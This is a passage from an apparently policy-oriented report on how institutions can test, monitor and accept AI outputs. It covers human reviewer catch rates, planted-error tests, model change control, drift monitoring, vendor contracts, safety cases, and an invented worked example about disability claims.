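The less experienced doctors did better only while they had the AI, since the remaining gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest loss of skill.

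Neither study measured whether doctors became worse at noticing wrong AI output, which is the skill a reviewer needs. A deployer can check whether its own reviewers are getting worse at this by retesting them every few months.

### Face-recognition arrests

A human review should have protected Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, jailed for cheque fraud after a face match. According to his complaint, department policy treats a match as only a lead, not proof of identity. He alleges that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, did not adequately verify the match. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. ID Tech reports that the judge saw "good reason" to believe Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio's name. If so, a second review failed too, because whoever approved the warrant lacked the information to question the match.

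Osorio's arrest is one of more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a woman who spent six months in jail. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated a match as probable cause without corroborating evidence.

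McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that Jacksonville police made the same mistake with lists of possible matches. The people they wrongly arrested included a 38-year-old father, who lost his freedom and $45,000. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) links his case and others to investigations that lacked rigour.

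Nobody can calculate a catch rate from these cases, because police don't publish how often a detective checks a match and discards it. Detectives may catch most false matches, but a police force that offers only its written policy has no evidence that they do. Law firms can have the same problem. According to Williams, the firm in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* had a policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing AI fabrications.

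### What a deployer should have to show

Before an institution gives a deployer credit for human review, it should ask whether the reviewer sees the material the system worked from. A detective checking a facial recognition match needs the original still and the full list of candidates as well as the top name. A doctor checking an AI summary needs the patient's record, because without it the doctor is unlikely to notice that the summary left out an allergy.

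Reviewers also need enough time to use this material. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how the number of look-ups allowed affected an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts containing planted errors against companies' financial statements. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. People may behave differently, but they too have to compare a draft with its source. The deployer can easily calculate how much time they have for each item. If a drug company allows 200 hours a year for checking the labels on 10,000 side-effect reports, each report gets 72 seconds.

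A reviewer's authority to disagree with the system is harder to demonstrate. A caseworker who can accept an output with one click but must write a page to reject it will probably accept too many. The deployer should show that rejecting an output takes little more effort than accepting it, and give examples where a reviewer overruled the system and the reviewer's decision stood.

The most direct evidence is a *planted-error test*, in which the deployer puts known errors into the reviewer's ordinary work and counts how many the reviewer catches. Waiting for real errors takes too long, since at a 2% error rate a reviewer would have to check about 3,000 outputs to see 60 errors. Suppose the deployer plants 60 errors and the reviewers catch 54, or 90%. With 95% confidence, the true catch rate is at least 81%, so at the 2% error rate the deployer should assume that 0.38% of outputs will still be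 wrong after review, rather than 0.2%. The deployer should also have an expert check what the reviewers did to outputs that were already correct, to measure *w*.

The planted errors should resemble the errors the system actually makes and include omissions. To test AI reviewers, Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026). The best system caught 71, and the seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. If the test had excluded those seven, every system would have scored higher.

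Planted errors should also be rare, because reviewers who expect one in every second case will be more alert than usual. Before the output reaches a patient or a court, someone must remove any planted errors that the reviewers missed.

Even a careful test with planted errors may not predict performance on real ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, one AI checker flagged 24.6% of clinical notes with a planted omission but 51.7% of notes with a real one. Its false alarm rate also rose, from 2.7% to 22.4%. The deployer should therefore also have a second expert recheck a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted.

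### Reading the override rate

The *override rate* is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. Every deployer should record it, but a very low rate may mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers miss most of its errors. If reviewers override 0.4% of outputs, and every override corrects a real error, the system may be wrong 0.4% of the time, with reviewers catching every error, or 4% of the time, with reviewers catching a tenth of the errors and leaving 3.6% of outputs wrong. Williams makes the same point about the share of AI drafts that reviewers accept unchanged, which may be high because the tool is reliable or because the reviewer is lenient.

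The override rate becomes informative once the deployer has measured the system's error rate separately. If a test shows that the system is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers override only 0.4% of outputs, the reviewers cannot be catching more than a fifth of the errors. A high override rate is ambiguous, because reviewers may be rejecting correct outputs. An expert who rechecks a sample of the overrides can estimate how many were justified.

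The deployer must also define what counts as an override, because the acceptance rate depends on that definition. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a Dutch trial in which clinicians started from the AI's draft for 58% of 919 messages but kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in only 227, or 25% of the total.

If a deployer has an override rate but no planted-error test or other measurement of *d*, the institution should set *d* at zero and judge the showing on the system's own error rate.

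## Keeping the showing valid when the model or its use changes

A test result applies only to the version, settings and use that the deployer tested, and vendors often replace a model soon after releasing it. On 10 December 2026, OpenAI is due to shut down three GPT-5 models dated August 2025, according to a notice a customer quotes in the forum post *Clarification needed*. A hospital that spent the first six months testing one of them could use the results for about ten months.

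### Changes that can void a showing

A system can get worse even if the model inside it stays the same. Users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, complained about its quality in March and April 2026. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, explains that the models were not to blame. Anthropic had made three changes to the software around them:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering.
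- On 26 March it tried to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every later turn, and Claude seemed forgetful.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt the quality of the code in combination with other prompt changes.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and its tests did not reproduce the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), employees were using different builds from customers, the bug affected only resumed sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April. Companies whose own software used the models directly through the API were not affected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter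 quality controls*.

A deployer therefore has to watch for more than a new version number. Other changes can also make its test results out of date:

- The vendor may replace the model automatically. Microsoft scheduled upgrades of some customers' GPT-4o systems from 9 March 2026, according to Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*.
- A connected tool may change. For example, a system that looks up drug interactions may give different advice after the database's publisher reorganises it.
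- The inputs may change. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alarms.
- People may use the output for a new purpose, as the Cleveland detective did with a Clearview lead.

### The FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA review such changes as part of the original submission. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025), the later version removed references to Biden-era AI policy.

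A plan has three parts. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether it will apply to every device or only to some sites. The *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, release the update and inform users. The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the tests will control the risks.

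The FDA's 2024 edition includes a hypothetical example of software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under the protocol, the new version must raise significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank. If the original detects 90% of unstable patients and the margin is two percentage points, the manufacturer must show that the new version detects more than 88%. Once the new version meets both requirements, the manufacturer can update the label, tell users and release it without another submission.

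In a variation on this example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to claim this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. It would probably also need one if it made a planned change without following the protocol, for example by using a different source of correct answers. Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for software that helps doctors assess skin lesions would not cover a version for patients. If a manufacturer deviates from its plan, the FDA can take legal action, including seizing the device.

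Comparing each update with the original device prevents the gradual decline that can occur along a chain of predicates. Congress similarly required competitors' devices to be compared with the predicate as it was before any changes under the predicate's change plan.

A study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168, or 16.7%. Inconsistent public records may explain part of the difference. In *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, researchers had to resolve conflicts between the FDA's database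 and its device summaries for 9 of 34 devices with plans. None of the 34 summaries described continuous monitoring or specified how much performance decline would trigger retraining.

A hospital can also miss an update made under a plan. Among the devices in Dabek's study whose plans explained how users would learn of changes, 70% used the label or instructions and 30% used direct correspondence. The hospital should ask the manufacturer to message a named person about changes.

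*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update, made under a plan, to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors recognise a lung-scarring disease on CT scans. Some of the researchers are affiliated with its maker, IMVARIA, which added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to the model's inputs. On the same 300 patients, the new version detected 37 of the 83 who had the disease and the old one detected 34, a difference that could be due to chance. If the lung capacity is missing, the software uses the old version.

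The plan's generous margin allowed sensitivity to fall by up to ten percentage points. The original version detected only 41% of cases, so a new version could have missed almost a quarter of the patients the old one caught and still passed. If IMVARIA tests many future versions on the same 300 patients, one may pass by luck.

According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification unless the provider defined the change in advance, but it does not specify how much detail is enough. A plan also covers only anticipated changes, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative devices often cannot foresee changes.

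A deployer outside medicine can write its own plan for changes and ask the receiving institution to accept it with the original showing. The drug company that sorts side-effect reports could list "a newer version of the same model" as a planned change and promise to repeat the original test with the same acceptance bar. Using the model to sort reports in Spanish would need a new showing.

### Monitoring and detection delay

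A deployer also has to detect changes that nobody planned or announced. Incident reports are a poor way to do this, because a gradual decline in performance produces no single incident to report. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, point out that such a decline does not qualify for the FDA's adverse event database.

For every output, the deployer should record the input, the full answer, the model version, the prompt and settings, the tools the system used and what the reviewer did. An expert should check a random sample of outputs without seeing the reviewer's decision. The deployer should add cases where mistakes are rare but serious, such as side-effect reports the model labelled "not serious", and analyse them separately.

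Suppose a system had an error rate of 1% when the institution accepted it, and the rate has doubled to 2%. In 1,000 checked outputs, the deployer should expect about 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. Because these counts vary by chance, the deployer needs a threshold between them. If it raises an alarm at 16 or more errors, the binomial distribution gives these probabilities:

- If the rate is still 1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%.
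- If the rate is now 2%, the chance of detecting the change is about 85%.

A much smaller sample would not be enough. With 200 checked outputs and an alarm at 5 errors, the chance of a false alarm is still about 5%, but the chance of detecting the change is only about 37%.

If the drug company checks one in ten of its 10,000 reports a year, it needs a year to check 1,000. In that time, the doubled error rate causes about 100 extra wrong labels. A busier company that also checked one in ten would finish sooner but make the same number of extra mistakes, because 10,000 outputs would still pass before it checked 1,000. Checking only one in 100 would allow about 1,000 extra mistakes. The institution should therefore decide how many extra errors it can tolerate and use that to set the share of outputs to check.

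A deployer can detect changes to the system itself much faster by rerunning a fixed set of cases every night. Innolitics proposed this to the FDA in 2024 as a way to catch a vendor that changes a model without notice. Nobody has to mark the answers. If five of 1,000 labels usually change overnight, a deployer will notice when 80 do. The rerun should use the same product and settings as the staff, including resumed sessions if they use them. Otherwise it may miss a problem, as Anthropic's tests did.

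The nightly test can't detect a change in the patients, because its cases stay the same. To detect one, the deployer can compare recent inputs with those in the original test. Afdideh and colleagues tried this with 34 measurements from patients at two hospitals. Their method flagged every batch of 500 patients from the second hospital and raised no false alarms on batches from the first. It was much less reliable with batches of 25. The method detects only that the patients are different, so the deployer still needs checked outputs to find out whether the model makes more mistakes on them.

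### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. The manufacturer could periodically repeat the original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

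The monitoring may have to cover the foundation model as well as the finished device, according to the law firm Katten. The FDA is asking how a manufacturer should detect and evaluate changes by the model's developer. Covington notes that possible answers include contract terms and technical controls. For changes in general, the FDA is considering controls that range from only documenting the change in the manufacturer's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation first, according to Arnold & Porter.

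Innolitics, which would gain business if the FDA required less evidence before sale and more monitoring afterward, argues that a study before sale tests one version at one moment, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. Monitoring also costs a company less before it has any revenue. But patients are exposed to errors until monitoring detects them. That risk is reasonable for a device whose mistakes are mild and easy to notice. For an app that tells people with chest pain whether to go to hospital, 100 extra wrong answers could include several deaths, so the FDA should not reduce the evidence it requires before sale.

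Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also identifies a gap in the current quality rules. They require manufacturers to re-verify a released device when its design changes, but a generative AI device may drift without any distinct change.

### Ending acceptance and reopening decisions

When an institution accepts a system, it should also decide how that acceptance will end. Regulators and courts use several methods, which work best together.

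| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Acceptance ends unless someone brings new evidence | A fault may appear earlier |
| Recall | The manufacturer corrects or removes the product, sometimes on a regulator's order | Somebody must first find the fault |
| Airworthiness directive | The authority orders every operator of an aircraft type to fix an unsafe condition | The authority may order too weak a fix |
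| Reopening | A court or agency reviews decisions it has already made | It is slow and depends on good records |

An expiry date keeps the burden of proof on the deployer, whereas with the other methods, acceptance continues until somebody proves something is wrong. EU certificates for medical devices last at most five years, which is too long for a language model that its vendor will retire in 16 months. An institution could set the limit at one year or the model's shutdown date, whichever comes first.

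An airworthiness directive binds the airlines that fly an aircraft as well as its manufacturer. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered operators to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but this did not prevent a second crash. In November 2020, another directive required operators to install new software before the aircraft could carry passengers again. Most institutions that receive AI output have no comparable power. For example, a trial court can exclude a face match in one case, but police elsewhere can keep using the same program.

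When a version of an AI system turns out to be faulty, the institution should review past decisions that relied on it, because its outputs may already have harmed people. In 2017, Massachusetts prosecutors dropped more than 21,000 drug cases that had relied on Annie Dookhan, a state chemist who had falsified test results. Her misconduct had become public in 2012, so many defendants waited about five years. An institution can act faster if the deployer's records list every output from the faulty version. The review should go back to the last date a test showed the system was working, because the fault may have begun long before anyone noticed it.

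The deployer can rerun the affected cases on a corrected version of the model and have a person examine those where the answer changes. In its guidance on change control plans, the FDA asks manufacturers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data and make the new results available to patients, and whether they have a plan for restoring an earlier version.

### What a deployer can promise about a vendor's model

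A deployer can promise to offer output only from model versions it has tested, even though it can't promise that a vendor's model will stay the same. This requires a way to find out which version is running and enough time to test the next one.

Vendors' usual terms may not allow enough time. OpenAI gives at least three months' notice before retiring some specialised models but as little as two weeks for previews, according to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, and it can shorten these periods for safety reasons. A deployer should ask for a contract that includes:

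- a fixed, dated version of the model, with automatic upgrades switched off
- notice of changes to default settings, built-in instructions and safety filters as well as to the model
- a period when both the old and new versions are available, long enough to repeat the test
- prompt warning of known faults, with the dates on which they began and ended
- access to the old version afterwards, in case of disputes.

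"Pinning" a version in this way has limits. Vendors often offer a general name, such as "gpt-5-mini", alongside dated versions, and can change which model the general name refers to. The customer who quoted OpenAI's shutdown notice had correctly chosen a dated version, but could not tell whether the notice also covered the general name. A dated version can also become unsafe to keep using if someone discovers a security flaw in it.

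A small clinic has little power to negotiate, but it can join with others or buy through a supplier that has agreed to these terms. It could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and run a copy on its own computers. The vendor can't change or withdraw that copy, but the clinic has to maintain it and may have to accept a less capable model.

If the vendor has to replace a model overnight to fix a security flaw, the deployer should stop offering the model's output until the new version passes the test. The deployer therefore needs enough trained staff to do the work without the system until then.

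## A complete showing, worked through and judged

A careful deployer has a statement of use, test results, a record of how its reviewers performed and a contract with the vendor. The receiving institution must decide whether these documents together justify relying on the output. Engineers in dangerous industries arrange such evidence in a *safety case*, also called an *assurance case*. It starts with a top claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each, with an argument for why it is enough. A good safety case also lists its *defeaters*, the doubts that would make a claim fail if correct.

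For example, a hospital's top claim might be that emergency staff can rely on a sepsis alert. A supporting claim might be that the alert catches at least 60% of cases, with a local test as evidence. One defeater would be that the doctors who decided which patients had sepsis had already seen the alerts. An independent review of a sample of cases could remove this doubt.

### Where safety cases come from

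*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal beginning of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The petrochemical, military and rail industries adopted them later. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* explains that the argument in a safety case is usually about risk, so the organisation must show that it has understood and dealt with every relevant danger. Under a compliance approach, by contrast, a technology counts as safe if it meets specified technical standards, even though a model could meet them all and still misread a doctor's handwriting.

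England's National Health Service (NHS) requires two safety cases for most digital tools. The manufacturer writes one, which it can reuse for every customer. Each organisation that deploys the tool must then write its own, assessing the risks in its setting. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, deployers have a right to see the manufacturer's report.

Few deployers have both documents. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Among the tools with usable data, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither on record. A tool without these documents may still be safe, but its deployer has nothing to show for it. Part of the reason so few have them is probably that nobody monitors compliance centrally.

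### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed and touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

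The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on it. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the official review's summary, which found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hot pipe was among them. BAE gave its customer, a Ministry of Defence team, the impression that the work was complete, and the team later rated the fire risk "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

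The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. But it did contain a warning, and anyone who had asked about each hazard it listed as open would have ended up asking about the pipe.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, called the result "paper safety". *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen faults he had found in military safety cases. Many of the cases were long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Outside consultants often wrote them without having seen the aircraft. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in its safety case, and very few knew it existed.

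Haddon-Cave still considered the method invaluable. He wanted to rename the documents "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to help write them. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases. A new name alone would have done little. The Nimrod's safety case failed mainly because nobody with the authority to reject it read it critically.

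### Safety cases for AI

Researchers have adapted the method to the most capable AI models, mainly to argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes sixteen arguments a developer could use and rates each for practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems, but gives none full marks on all three.

Feakins and colleagues object that this work uses the term "safety case" but keeps little of its substance. The work is mostly about whether a finished model passes tests before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, not because it stayed in the air during a test. They also criticise a published example that supports the claim "no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence but no argument for why that evidence is enough.

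A deployer can only partly meet this objection, because it did not make the decisions about training. But it can document its own decisions, such as why it chose the system, which uses it ruled out and how it will stop using the system.

OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before it continues any training run that uses reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Most deployers have an easier task, because they offer one kind of output for one use.

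*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters in a table and marks the unresolved ones as open, which is a useful practice for any deployer. One open entry is that employees who keep using AI agents may change their behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. An open defeater shows where the evidence is incomplete, but it doesn't mean the case has failed. The Nimrod's hazards were also marked open, so the label helps only if someone has to decide whether to proceed despite each one.

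### An invented example: work limitations in medical files

This example and its figures are invented. Each year, 20,000 of a state benefits agency's disability claims go to a hearing. The agency wants hearing officers, who work for a separate hearings office, to accept a language model's list of each claimant's work limitations. The agency is the deployer, and the hearings office is the receiving institution. The setting is realistic, since the US Social Security Administration can now obtain complete, structured medical records within seconds or minutes (Robles, 2026, *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*).

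The agency states the use as follows:

The model reads an adult claimant's medical file and lists every work limitation that a doctor recorded, such as "cannot lift more than 10 pounds", with its dates and page number. A caseworker checks the list against the file. The hearing officer uses the list instead of searching the file. The model does not judge whether the claimant can work.

A *material error* is an omission, addition or change that could alter the officer's decision. If the list omits a limitation, someone who cannot work may lose their income for months while they appeal. If it adds one, the state may pay a benefit it does not owe. The agency considers the omission worse because the claimant is usually less able to afford the loss.

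The agency set the acceptance bar at a 2% error rate after experts rechecked 1,000 lists that caseworkers had prepared by hand and found material errors in 24, or 2.4%. Each claimant's whole file counts as one case. If the agency had counted documents instead, and each file had ten, a 2% error rate could have meant a mistake in about 18% of claims.

Before the test, the agency gives the hearings office a dated plan. The plan says that files containing handwriting must meet the bar separately, because software often misreads handwriting. The top claim is that hearing officers can rely on the list when they decide a claim. It depends on six others:

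1. The statement of use matches what officers will do.
2. No more than 2% of the model's lists contain a material error.
3. People who do not gain from a good result have checked the test.
4. Caseworkers' review does not push the error rate above the bar.
5. Claimants can see the list and correct it before the hearing.
6. The first five claims will remain true when the model changes.

The hearings office should judge each claim separately. Excellent test results cannot make up for a missing plan for updates, because the top claim depends on all six.

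### Judging the file

**Use.** The main concern is that officers will ask the model for more than a list. The agency addressed this by giving them a finished document and no way to type a question. Some limitations are also missing from the file because the claimant never told a doctor about them. The hearings office therefore accepts the claim about use on the condition that officers still ask every claimant about limitations that are not on the list.

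**Error rate.** The agency tests the system on 1,200 files drawn at random from the previous year's claims. Two nurses who have not seen the model's lists read each file, and a doctor settles their disagreements. The upper bounds come from the exact binomial formula at 95% confidence.

| Files | Number | Material errors | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,200 | 9 | 0.75% | about 1.3% |
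| With handwriting | 150 | 4 | 2.7% | about 6% |
| Typed only | 1,050 | 5 | 0.5% | about 1.0% |

Files with handwriting are an eighth of the total but contain four of the nine errors, so the hearings office refuses the claim for those files and accepts it for typed ones. A careless institution would look only at the first row and accept the system for every file.

The agency could correctly object that the test has not shown the model to be bad at handwriting, since four errors in 150 files are compatible with a true error rate below 2%. But the agency has the burden of persuasion, so it loses if the question remains open. It also made this part of the test too small. With 150 files, even a model with a true error rate of 1% had only a 22% chance of passing, compared with about 80% with 1,000 files.

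A stronger objection is that caseworkers may read handwriting less accurately than the model does. If they make errors in 5% of these files, excluding the model hurts the claimants that the exclusion is meant to protect. The hearings office should ask the agency to measure caseworkers' error rate on the same 150 files. If the model makes fewer errors, a larger test becomes urgent. Meanwhile, the agency should report whether claimants with handwritten records wait longer for a hearing, since many of them may be patients at small clinics.

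The agency does not need to retest the typed files, because it had promised in advance to judge files with handwriting separately. The typed files also pass comfortably, since even a stricter 99% bound would be only about 1.2%.

The exclusion depends on software that detects handwriting. When the agency tests it on 300 files with handwriting, it classifies six as typed, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 4%. At that rate, up to 100 of the 2,500 such files a year might reach the model. With an error rate of 6%, they would add about six wrong lists a year. The hearings office records this defeater as open and accepts the risk, because six is few compared with the 175 wrong lists that the 17,500 typed files could produce at the upper bound of their error rate.

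**Outside check.** The nurses who supplied the correct answers might have missed a limitation that the model also missed, and the results would not show such errors. A university team therefore rereads 600 typed files that the agency had marked as correct and finds no errors, so the true rate of missed errors is probably below 0.5%. Even if the error rates reached both this limit and the 1.0% bound, the total would be about 1.5%, still within the bar. The team also confirms that the agency drew the files at random and wrote the plan before the test.

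The agency pays the university a fixed fee and cannot block publication. The hearings office could find further terms to ask for in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, which has protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes with outside assessors. The office accepts the claim after the team names the files it read, which QinetiQ could not have done for the Nimrod.

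**Caseworkers' review.** The agency plants 60 errors in caseworkers' ordinary work, and they catch 48, or 80%. They catch 29 of the 30 added or altered limitations but only 19 of the 30 omissions. Four of the model's five errors on typed files were omissions, so with that mix caseworkers would catch only about 70% of its errors. Because the test was small, their true catch rate for omissions could be as low as 47%.

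The hearings office uses 47% for all errors to be cautious, which reduces the worst-case error rate from 1.5% to about 0.8%. An expert also checks 300 lists that were correct before review and finds that caseworkers spoiled none. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, so the total after review could be about 1.8%. The office accepts the claim because this is within the bar, but it gives the agency no credit for making the lists safer. It recommends that caseworkers search each file for words such as "avoid" and "restrict" before they open the model's list, which should help them notice omissions.

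**Disclosure to claimants.** Twenty days before the hearing, the agency sends each claimant the list, a statement that AI produced it, and instructions for correcting it or asking a person to prepare a new one. When the agency tests the letter on 50 claimants, 41 can explain what to do if the list is wrong. The other nine are a concern, because people who are ill or read poorly are the least likely to object. The agency had planned to send the medical file only on request, but the hearings office will not accept the agency's claim about disclosure until every claimant gets the file with the list, since nobody can spot an omission without the file. The office also requires the agency to publish the test report so that claimants' lawyers can challenge it, but it does not count on claimants to catch errors.

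**Changes.** The contract fixes the model version and requires the vendor to give the agency 90 days' notice before withdrawing it. The agency promises to test any new version on new files, to the same standard, before using it. An expert will also recheck 150 typed lists a month. The hearings office accepts the claim for one year or until the vendor withdraws the version, whichever comes first.

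Once the agency has corrected its disclosure plan, the hearings office accepts the showing and lets officers rely on the lists for typed files of adult claimants. Caseworkers will prepare the rest by hand. Refusing the whole system would be hard to defend, because its error rate on typed files is probably well below the caseworkers' rate of 2.4% without it. The test took about 1,800 hours if each of the two nurses spent 45 minutes on a file, but if a list saves 30 minutes of staff time per claim, the agency will save 8,750 hours a year.

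### The vendor's update in month four

In the fourth month, the vendor announces that it will withdraw the model version in 90 days. The agency tests the replacement on 600 new typed files and finds 7 errors. The observed error rate is 1.2%, but the upper bound is about 2.2%, which is too high, so the new version fails. It would have passed with six errors. A manager may be tempted to call one of the seven immaterial, but the two nurses and the doctor must decide that without knowing how many errors the test allows.

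The agency keeps using the old version and examines the failures. In five of the seven files, the new version left out a limitation that had an end date, such as "no lifting until June", apparently treating it as irrelevant. The agency changes its instructions to the model and tests the revised system on 1,050 new typed files. It finds four errors, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.9%.

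The hearings office accepts the new version for typed files three weeks before the old one is withdrawn. If the second test had failed too, caseworkers would have had to prepare every list by hand from the day of the withdrawal. Keeping enough caseworkers to do this reduces the savings the agency can claim.

### What to ask for at different stakes

A small office cannot produce a file like this for every tool, and most tools do not need one. Stakes depend on how much harm an error would do and how much the decision relies on the output. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that its focus groups widely supported requirements that rise with risk. The table below combines the practices and calculations from the preceding sections. It is not an existing standard, and no regulator has endorsed it.

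| | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sorting post for clerks, who can redirect a misplaced letter | Summarising a file that the decision-maker also reads | Replacing the search of a file when someone's income, health or freedom depends on it |
| Statement of use | One paragraph | The same, with excluded uses and the person who checks the output | The same, with the harm from each kind of error, rated by someone outside the project |
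| Error rate | About 60 local cases without an error, which supports "below 5%" | About 300 local cases without an error, which supports "below 1%", or more cases if some errors are likely | An upper bound below the bar for each important group, often from 1,000 or more cases |
| Human review | A description of who reviews what | Override records and a rechecked sample | A planted-error test that includes omissions |
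| Outside check | None | A colleague outside the project re-marks a sample | Independent evaluators who can see the cases and publish |
| People affected | A general notice that the institution uses AI | A notice and a way to correct errors | The output, the source material and the test report before the decision |
| Changes | A quick recheck after an update | A fixed version and a repeat of the test before switching | The same, with continuous monitoring and an expiry date |

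The case numbers are starting points, and an institution with a stricter bar needs more cases, however it labels the stakes.

A long file can satisfy every row of the table on paper and still be weak. Haddon-Cave's faults, and seven "traps" that he quotes from the safety engineer Tim Kelly, suggest several warning signs that also apply to AI:

- The file reports no failed tests, excluded cases or open doubts.
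- A serious risk has "further work needed" beside it, with no name or date.
- The people who use the system every day did not help write the file and have not read it.
- The file gives an accuracy figure without the number of cases, or an acceptance bar without the date someone set it.
- The outside reviewer checked that the deployer followed its procedure but did not look at any of the system's answers.
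- A diagram connects every claim to a document, but nobody explains why the document supports the claim.
- The deployer relies on years of use without complaints and cannot say who was looking for errors.
- The file describes a model version that the deployer no longer uses.
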